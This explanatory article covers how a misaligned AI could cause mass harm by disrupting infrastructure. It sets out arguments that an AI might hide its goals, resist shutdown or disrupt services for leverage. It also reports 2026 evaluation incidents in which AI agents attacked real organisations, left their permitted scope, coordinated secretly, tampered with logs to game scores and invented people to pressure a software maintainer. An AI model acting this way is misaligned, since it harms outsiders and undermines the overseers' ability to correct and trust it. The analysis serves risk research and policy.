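# How a misaligned AI could cause mass harm by disrupting logistics, food supply, water and the internet

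## What does the claim say, and what counts as mass harm?

Researchers think a misaligned AI could kill or impoverish large numbers of people in several ways, one of which is disrupting critical infrastructure. The claim is that an AI system could act against the intentions of the people who built it and use it, and interrupt shipping and freight, fertiliser production, food distribution, water treatment or the core services of the internet. If the disruption were widespread and lasted long enough, large numbers of people would die or lose their livelihoods. The AI would not need a weapon, because cities depend on steady deliveries of food, fuel and clean water, and most of the harm would come from shortages.

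No misaligned AI has caused mass harm by disrupting logistics, food supply, water or the internet. The case for taking the risk seriously is an inference from related evidence, mainly past failures of ports, power grids and networks, and how AI systems have behaved in tests and in ordinary use.

The worry that people might lose control of thinking machines is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised it. The link to infrastructure is more recent. In 2019 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published the essay "What failure looks like", part of which describes a world that relies on automated systems for much of its daily running. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack exposes some of those systems to conditions unlike those they were trained in, and they misbehave. This disrupts the conditions for other systems, and eventually people cannot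 fix the problem. Christiano called this a correlated automation failure.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 survey by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, includes infrastructure among a wider set of dangers. The summary from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks directs, divides these dangers into malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents and "rogue AIs". It recommends keeping AI systems away from the oversight of critical infrastructure unless someone has proved them safe. In Christiano's story, the failing systems already run the infrastructure. The survey also allows for an AI that hacks into computers or seizes physical infrastructure from outside. An operator can refuse to put an AI in charge of a waterworks, but that would not stop an AI from breaking in.

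### Misalignment, loss of control and infrastructure

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. It need not be conscious or hostile, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe. A common explanation for misalignment is that developers train a system on something they can measure, which turns out to differ from what they wanted. The Center's summary gives the example of an AI that learned a boat-racing game by collecting points. It circled to collect them and did not finish the race.

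Loss of control is a narrower idea. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) uses the term for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. General-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Over a hundred experts contributed to the report, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each named someone to its advisory panel, so its definition has more authority than any single research group's.

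The wording has changed since the 2025 edition, which used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) complained that this phrase left open whether a possible but very hard recovery would count. Under the new wording, it does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme for responding to incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", and the "extremely costly" case is probably the more relevant one for infrastructure. A government might be able to halt a runaway AI by switching off large parts of the networks it runs on, but those networks also carry payments, delivery orders and hospital records.

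Other official definitions are looser. The code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that this arguably already happens, and cite a coding agent that wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. People regained control of that agent without much trouble, so the incident would fall well outside the stricter definition.

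An AI can also cause mass harm without gaining lasting control. Operators might shut it down within the hour and still face months of repairs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gains it. For example, a government that cannot communicate or move supplies has lost much of its control over events.

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, water, transport and communications, whose failure endangers lives or the economy. Operational technology means the computers that run these systems' physical equipment, such as pumps, cranes and valves. It does not include the office computers that handle email and billing. The distinction matters because an intruder who has only read a water company's email has not affected its pumps.

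### Why the cause matters

When a water pump stops, the people it supplies lose water whatever the cause. But how we judge the risk depends heavily on whether an AI departed from its instructions, a person told an obedient AI to do damage, or software broke.

In a case of misuse, the harmful goal belongs to the user. The AI may be working exactly as its user wants, and making it more obedient would make things worse. If a criminal gang uses an AI to break into a utility, that is good evidence that AI systems have the skill and that the utility's defences are poor, but it is almost no evidence about whether an AI would do such a thing unasked. Laboratory tests in which a model disobeys or deceives are evidence about its tendency to misbehave, but they don't show whether it could do any damage outside the laboratory.

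Ordinary software faults are the best evidence on the consequences of disruption, because they show how far real outages spread and how long they last. Estimates based on these faults could be too low, because a capable misaligned AI might change its behaviour when engineers start repairs, which a bug does not do. The estimates could also be too high, because a faulty update can reach a vast number of machines at once through a channel their owners trust, while an AI acting without permission would have to find such a channel itself.

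Real cases will often be mixed. The agent that wiped the database could be called either disobedient or defective. Sienicki and Sienicki add organisational failure, in which managers, developers and regulators each make a decision that is sensible on its own but together give a poorly tested system far too much authority. Stix and colleagues doubt that solving alignment would remove the danger, because what they call pure malfunctions could still occur in systems with wide access. An account of misaligned AI therefore covers only part of what could go wrong, though some defences, such as the ability to run a service by hand, work against all of these causes.

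### From costly disruption to extinction

"Catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes. The smallest are costly disruptions, in which services stop and firms lose money but few people suffer lasting harm. In a 2011 assessment that Stix and colleagues describe, the US Department of Homeland Security treated such an event as a national matter once direct economic losses reached $100 million for hazards such as floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, or $1 billion (about $1.4 billion after adjusting for inflation) for cyberattacks on data.

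Mass harm is death, serious injury or destitution on a scale far beyond an ordinary accident. No single number marks where it begins. The best-known legal figure is in California's Senate Bill 53 of September 2025, a transparency law for developers of the most powerful models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's public archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, and two of the types are relevant here. In the first, a model acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it. In the second, a model evades the control of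 its developer or user. An AI's attack on a port would seem to fall outside both types if a person closely supervised it, however many people died. It is also unclear whether weeks of lost trade at an undamaged port would count as loss of property.

The same act sets a lower threshold of harm for reporting. A loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury is a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report to the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to a suitable public authority within 24 hours. California is still adding to these rules. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, he announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight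 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

European law sets an even lower threshold, since one death is enough. Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The infrastructure clause is hard to satisfy because engineers eventually repair most things. On a strict reading, a month without clean water would not be irreversible, though it would soon qualify under the health clause. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 ties "serious" to an imminent threat, according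 to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm. DLA Piper notes that industry has broadly criticised the Act for leaving many of these terms vague.

That guidance applies only to what the Act calls high-risk systems. Freshfields, also a law firm, says that companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

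Legislators chose these numbers to decide when a company must assess or report something. A bad train crash can kill fifty people. Researchers tend to use a much higher threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global political and social order, as examples of catastrophic harm. For failures of food, water and transport, the useful range runs from thousands of deaths to Chin's millions.

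| Outcome | Meaning | Figures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Costly disruption | Services stop and money is lost, with little lasting injury | $100 million to about $1.4 billion for a national-level event in the US (Stix and colleagues) |
| Mass harm | Death, serious injury or destitution far beyond an ordinary accident | From more than 50 people, or $1 billion in property, in SB 53 (AGORA) to several million deaths (Chin) |
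| Collapse of a society | A large and persistent loss of the capacity to organise, produce and govern | No agreed figure (Sienicki and Sienicki) |
| Extinction | No living humans | None alive |

The last three rows differ more than they may seem to. A disaster that killed billions would still fall short of extinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain what happens to the survivors, who live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. They also distinguish the size of a collapse from its permanence. Two disasters with similar losses can lead to very different futures if only one leaves people with the knowledge and organisation to rebuild.

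Few published scenarios fall in the middle of this scale. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of AI loss of control, only 12 of them detailed enough to estimate the economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction and two in the disruption of critical national infrastructure. The estimated costs ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. The team concedes that economic cost is a rough measure of harm, and it can understate a famine in a poor country, which can kill a great many people while barely changing world output.

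### What a full argument has to establish

Sienicki and Sienicki break the argument for catastrophe into five steps: something goes wrong with an AI system or its use, this has serious effects in the world, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, and recovery fails. A hypothetical example shows how much each step requires.

Suppose a freight company lets an AI agent schedule containers at a large port, and the agent starts to act against its instructions. This is the initiating failure, and it hasn't harmed anyone yet. It has real-world effects only if the agent's actions reach the cranes or the records needed to find containers. Even then, closing one port mostly just costs money, because ships go elsewhere. The harm spreads if other ports fail too, either because they share the same weakness (a common-cause failure) or because the diverted ships overwhelm them (a cascading failure).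 Intervention fails if the staff can neither shut the agent out nor switch to paper and radio. Recovery fails if the people who depend on those ports run out of food or medicine before the backlog clears.

Evidence for one of these steps does little to support the next. A test in which a model ignores its instructions supports only the initiating failure. A long port strike provides evidence about stocks and backlogs, but not about what happens when an AI is interfering. A result about AI behaviour and an estimate of the harm from a power failure don't make a complete argument without evidence for the steps between them.

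Each extra step a scenario needs also makes it less likely. If each of five steps had a 50 per cent chance, all five would happen about 3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, the figure would be about 59 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and multiplying them is valid only if each one is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. An AI capable enough to stop a port's cranes may also be capable enough to frustrate the people trying to restart them, so treating those two steps as unrelated would make the estimate too low. Some routes also skip steps. For example, a single action that hit many places at once would not need to spread.

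Sienicki and Sienicki write the last part of the chain, the probability of reaching a permanent disaster through a catastrophe, as P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q). Q is the chance that humanity, once in the catastrophe, avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of influence over its own future. A high Q is a reason to doubt that disrupted infrastructure would end humanity, but it offers little reassurance about mass harm, the risk of which depends almost entirely on P(catastrophe).

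A claim of mass harm is therefore easier to prove, because recovery only has to come too late, not fail permanently. How soon it must come depends on the service. People without drinking water need it back within days, whereas a missed fertiliser delivery does its damage at the next harvest.

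## Why would a misaligned AI disrupt systems it depends on?

AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and people to maintain them. An AI that wrecked the power grid would soon stop working too. This dependence seems to give any capable AI a good reason to leave critical infrastructure alone, and it may be the best argument for doubting the threat. How much protection it offers depends on how the disruption happens.

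A misaligned AI could lead to disruption in four main ways. An AI that runs part of a service could run it badly. An agent, which is an AI that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, could damage a service while working on something else. An AI could disrupt a service on purpose, to gain leverage over people or keep them from switching it off. Or people could shut down infrastructure themselves to stop an AI. Only deliberate disruption requires an AI that plans ahead, and the AI needs long-term goals only if it is seeking lasting power.

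### An AI that runs a service badly

An AI doesn't need long-term goals to cause a food shortage. Suppose a food distributor lets an AI decide how much stock to hold, and judges it by how little food goes to waste. The AI does well on this measure by keeping stocks very low, but when a port closes, the shelves empty.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) studies how people lose control of systems that contain an AI. STAMP is a model of accidents from industries where mistakes can kill. In this model, a controller keeps a process within safe limits by sending it commands and watching the results. STPA is the hazard analysis method that goes with it. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw the loop of commands and feedback. They then look for ways the controller might fail to give a needed command, give an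 unneeded one, or give one at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time, and ask why each mistake would happen. The method suits AI because it can find accidents in which every component works as its makers intended.

The paper works through one case in full, a hypothetical one unrelated to infrastructure. An intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag any plan for a bombing. In one version, the developers have optimised the agent to flag certain terms. The officers also need the reasoning behind each flag, but the agent ignores that requirement, so they act too late. In another, training has made the agent put so much weight on privacy that it doesn't flag a threat if doing so would identify someone.

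Sometimes the overseers make things worse. The agent starts to rely on patterns that predict bomb plots better than the officers' chosen terms do. The officers notice that it is skipping messages that contain the terms and force it to go back to using them, which makes a missed plot more likely. In another version, the agent has its own goals, predicts which of its decisions the officers will check, and complies only on those.

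Several of the causes Barrett and colleagues identify could apply to a port or a waterworks. Managers may overestimate an AI and give it a job it can't do. Conditions may change so much that earlier safety checks are no longer valid. People may relax the rules after a long period without accidents, even though that period may only have been luck. An organisation may depend on an AI so heavily that its managers won't switch the AI off even when they know they should.

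The analysis shows how such failures could happen, but not how often they would. It also leaves out interactions between AI systems in different organisations. These matter for mass harm, because one badly run distributor would not starve a country. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* does include them among its accidental losses of control. In one example, many AI systems compete for a resource such as energy so quickly that they deplete it before anyone can intervene.

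### Damage as a side effect

An AI can also damage a service it has no part in running. Suppose someone tells an agent to finish a huge calculation by the evening, and the agent takes over every computer it can reach. Some of them belong to a freight company, whose lorries stop running. Nobody told the agent to avoid this, and it succeeded by its only measure, which was finishing the calculation on time.

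Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an AI might gather resources because they can improve its chances of completing its task, even if it has no interest in them for their own sake. Whether it does so depends on the AI and the limits on it.

The agent's goal in this example expires in the evening, so it loses nothing if the power fails next week. Its dependence on the grid therefore gives it no reason to be careful. An agent with a longer task might have a reason to be careful, but it might not know which computers it depends on. The coding agent that wiped a company's production database did this kind of damage on a small scale. To cause mass harm, an agent would need very wide access, or many copies of one model would have to make the same mistake at once.

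### Disruption on purpose

An AI with an unfinished goal has some reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't finish the goal once it is off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that it might be rational for an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself to end its dependence on humans altogether, then make sure they could never disable it. While it was weaker than people, it would do better to hide its goals and pretend to be aligned. Any deal it made with them would probably last only until it could take over.

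A misaligned AI could interrupt a service, or threaten to, until people gave in to a demand. It could also disrupt infrastructure to hinder the people trying to find it and shut it down. Neither requires lasting destruction. A striking transport union wants the trains to run again once it has won, and an AI that ruined a port could no longer offer to reopen it in exchange for what it wanted.

An AI would have reason to resist a shutdown tonight if its goal would still be unfinished tomorrow, but a bid for lasting control makes sense only if its goals stretch over years. Both arguments concern what would be rational for an AI that had these goals and the ability to act on them. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, it doesn't follow that every capable AI would seek power or resist intervention.

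### People shut infrastructure down

RAND, an American research organisation, has used role-play to study how officials might react to a runaway AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. The exercise opens after a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

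In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down any equipment that might be infected and to cut critical infrastructure off from attack. They did not know which systems to disconnect first, whether the government could do it, or how it would affect wider society. The scenario included the option of shutting down digital systems, so the exercise can't show that officials would think of it unprompted. But it suggests that people with experience of government might favour a shutdown before they knew how much harm it would do.

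*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends planning for such measures. In the most severe class of incident, in which an AI is deliberately undermining human control, they include shutting down power and production to prevent something even worse, despite the extreme harm to society. Disruption could happen this way whatever the AI's goals are, and even if the AI isn't dangerous, as long as the people in charge believe it is.

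### The self-defeat objection

The objection that an AI would be destroying what it depends on is strongest against the most extreme scenario, in which an AI kills everyone at once. In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI could be at least that deadly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, responded with the essay "A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself". TAI stands for transformative AI, roughly a system powerful enough to remake society. The essay's main point is that both sides can lose a conflict, so an AI that killed everyone would not necessarily have won.

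The argument starts with the electricity and chips an AI needs to run. People operate the grid that supplies the electricity, and its parts break and need replacing. The chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key firms at each step. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of the EU's reliance on large technology firms, also finds that a few companies dominate several stages of the process. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who learn it on the job, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. An AI that killed these people would destroy the system it depends on.

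The same is true beyond the chip industry. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that removing all the humans from any major sector of the economy would reduce its output to zero. Modern farms have far more machinery than medieval ones, but without people the machines would stand idle.

AI Impacts considers four replies. First, a very capable AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself. But it couldn't be confident of that without practice, and if it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never tested. Second, it could use robots with hands as good as a person's, but they would still have to learn each trade. Third, it could practise first, but people would notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. Fourth, it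 could persuade or enslave the people who have the skills, but it would need all of them, in many countries, which is much harder than winning over a small group of its choosing.

Finally, an AI might not care whether it survives. According to AI Impacts, an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power or kill everyone. AI Impacts concedes that some humans kill others and then themselves, so the danger would not disappear. Its argument is somewhat persuasive for an AI that sets out to kill everyone, but much less so for one that causes a disaster by accident, which needs no motive.

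One commenter on the essay agrees that a power-seeking AI would need people for some time, and thinks the interesting question is how long. The commenter argues that the essay doesn't help answer this because the author never tried to think like an AI that wants to solve these problems, and so overstates the difficulties and misses obvious partial solutions.

That criticism seems fair. If chips last five years or more, an AI with a secure power supply might run for a long time before it needed new ones. It might also manage with far fewer chips than the world uses today. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that AI depends on physical equipment more than most earlier digital technologies did, but that this dependence would shrink if capable systems came to need fewer resources. These possibilities weaken the objection but don't defeat it, because somebody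 would still have to keep the power on.

### How long will AI need people?

In a January 2026 post, Cotra proposed a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to run mines, chip factories and power stations, and repair everything as it wore out. An AI that killed everyone before this point would also destroy itself.

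In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview, Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will stop needing humans within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology for the publication Understanding AI, puts the chance at under 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the interview, he wrote about small delivery robots that seemed to work well and looked ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Humanoid robots have a harder job. Their hands are much less capable than human ones, and a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out will never pay for itself. He thinks that even with a good prototype, building the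 hundred million or billion robots required would take 10 to 20 years. Knowledge is another obstacle. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left their machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies. Factories already make thousands a year, perhaps tens of thousands, and if production kept doubling, better software would soon have many bodies to control. She also expects companies to train AI on the unwritten skills of chip workers, because the demand for chips makes that profitable. A sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI systems to take over AI research first, then produce successors that can learn physical skills from far less data,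 which then spread through mines, factories and power stations.

Much of this dispute is about robots, so rapid progress in software would not settle it. According to Cotra, Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within 10 years. Both are watching how quickly humanoid robots improve and how many of them companies build.

An AI also wouldn't need to be completely self-sufficient to survive causing great harm. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, roughly 1 per cent of humanity or less, and Lee doesn't dispute this. Cotra wants researchers to track the number because if it fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could make a takeover much easier.

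Lee doubts that a few thousand people could ever be enough. Even if robots do 99 per cent of a job, a person has to be there to do the rest, and these jobs are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, somebody has to be at that mine. But he accepts that an AI could in theory direct willing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them.

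### How far the objection reaches

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, also treats self-sufficiency as a condition for extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. His team set aside lesser catastrophes, including the collapse of society. An AI could cause one of those without meeting the last condition. After causing a famine, for example, it could still rely on the engineers who survived. Cotra likewise thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while humans still did essential physical work.

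Partial disruption might do an AI very little harm. A blackout in one country would not stop a model whose copies run in several others. AI needs food and clean water only for the people who look after its equipment and supply chains, and a shortage could kill a great many others before it affected those workers.

An AI's dependence on these systems is even less of a safeguard against accidents and recklessness, because the AI would have to foresee the disaster and be careful enough to avoid it. People depend on power grids at least as much as AI does, and they still cause blackouts. Even an AI that intended a short, limited disruption could misjudge how far it would spread.

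The objection does make it unlikely that a far-sighted AI would deliberately launch a lasting, worldwide attack while it still needs a large human workforce. Such an AI would do better to wait, because people might end its dependence on them without any pressure from it. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their work once AI can handle its own production.

In an emergency shutdown, people would cut the power because the AI depends on it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its whole approach to containment on denying an AI the infrastructure it runs on, much of which people also need.

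## What have AI systems shown they can and will do?

Several AI models broke into real organisations' computers during safety tests in 2026, although the testers had meant them to attack only simulated ones. These incidents are some of the best evidence on inclination, meaning what an AI does without being asked. The evidence on ability comes mostly from exercises in which researchers order a model to attack a simulated network. An AI would need both the ability and the inclination to disrupt infrastructure deliberately. An AI with only the ability is dangerous mainly when a person misuses it.

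### Four incidents with Claude models

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can hack before it releases them. In a common kind of test, called capture the flag, a model has to break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of information. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which a model doing one of these exercises got into the systems of real outside organisations. The model had been told it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

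The incidents involved four models and seven test runs. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company's name resembled the fictional target's. The model copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into accounts unrelated to the exercise, then stopped when it realized they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding that it couldn't abort its task.

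The damage was small. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that deliberately install new software to check it, and the repository removed the package within an hour. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of what its models wrote and did, and found no other case as serious. The behaviour may be less rare than that total makes it seem, because a first scan found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the transcripts.

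### Why Anthropic changed its account

Anthropic first described three of these incidents on 30 July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By its account, the models had mostly mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation, "arguably reasonably", and were just doing the exercise.

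By September, the company thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. To test whether the evidence justified this, researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as signs of a real system, but the model had clearly described only 1 per cent that way during the incident.

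The researchers also reran the model from chosen points in the incident with different evidence. When they added signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 wrote more often that it might be, but it continued about as often as before. It abandoned its route only when a line of text stated outright that the target was live on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those reruns it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

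A reminder to stay within the scope of the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of cases when nothing came after it, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. Mythos 5 admitted that it might be doing harm 27 per cent of the time when the researchers told it that its operators would not read the answer, compared with 13 per cent otherwise.

Anthropic concluded that the incidents showed two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. The company found no single cause in training. It also found no coordination between agents, no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

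This is Anthropic's judgement of its own products, though a fairly unflattering one. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff, but does not appear to have published its findings yet.

If Anthropic is right, the incidents are evidence that an AI can cause disruption as a side effect of another task, but they provide little evidence about an AI that seeks power. They also show that a model can harm outsiders while writing that no outsiders exist. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning to look for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim that nothing was real as true.

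### Agents that worked together and hid it

Agents made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have coordinated a hack. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board nobody had authorised.

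About 1,200 agents in separate environments used the board between 7 and 13 July while taking a test of hacking skill, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat, and they spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, including by tampering with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, that 700 agents took part in the attack, and that the investigators found spoofing in 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined.

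So Anthropic's finding of no coordination and no concealment does not hold for the whole industry. Coordination matters for mass harm because damage at one site is usually survivable, but a large group of agents could in principle act at many sites at once. The OpenAI agents, however, did all this for a modest goal, a better test score.

A few weeks later, AI models took unsanctioned actions during a hacking exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The models had internet access, and some of their developers' safety filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no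 real-world harm.

Nobody had designed these systems to cooperate, but one agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public.

AISI interprets these results cautiously. The exercise was very hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to think it could not succeed without breaking the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. The agents had not been told not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people, because AISI had not thought such instructions necessary. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that its actions were real.

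Still, the behaviour was fairly common under those conditions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went outside the permitted scope in 9 of its 43 runs. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, which may reflect luck or more careful testing.

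### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time.

The 30 per cent figure could be too high or too low. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is too high if some of them would have stopped had the targets been real. It could be too low because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In October, Anthropic and AISI each published a further analysis of the AISI incident, and both found that newer models misbehaved much less than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagreed about why. Anthropic suggested that better training might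 have helped, while AISI could not rule out that the models had recognised an evaluation and become cautious.

In September, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks plant harmful code in software that other people install. Newer models are therefore not necessarily safer, and a tendency that one developer has reduced can increase in another developer's models.

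### How well can AI attack industrial systems?

AISI measures hacking skill partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in a long series of steps. One range has 32 steps and imitates a company's office network. Another, called Cooling Tower, has seven steps and imitates an industrial control system, a form of operational technology. Researchers tell the models to attack, so the results are evidence of what the models can do, but not of whether they would attack without being told to.

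Until early 2026, the models did poorly on the industrial exercise. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The most recent ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the exercise's seven steps, and the best run reached three.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to complete the exercise. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the model got stuck in the ordinary office computing before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure does not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking operational technology. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck in the same part, according to The Decoder. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole exercise, succeeding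 in 3 of 10 attempts. It also completed the office exercise in 6 of 10 attempts.

| Models | Result on the seven-step industrial exercise |
|---|---|
| Most recent models up to February 2026 | Average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, with a maximum of 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

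The jump came within weeks, from a later version of the same model, and it fits a wider trend. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. In February, it estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in the set on every attempt, so those tasks can no longer be used to measure its limits.

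*Measuring AI Agents' Progress* found that giving a model ten times the computing budget improved its performance by up to 59 per cent and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

AISI does not seem to have published a newer score for the industrial exercise, possibly because it has had less access to the newest models. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of UK pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Given the pace of improvement before May, the score of 3 in 10 probably understates what the best models can now do.

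AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that in July 2026, the best models that anyone can download and run matched the hacking skill of leading private models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, a downloadable model would match its hacking skill between August and November 2026, though AISI warned that open models might not repeat the latest jump. This gap matters for containment because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that other people have copied.

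### What the simulation leaves out

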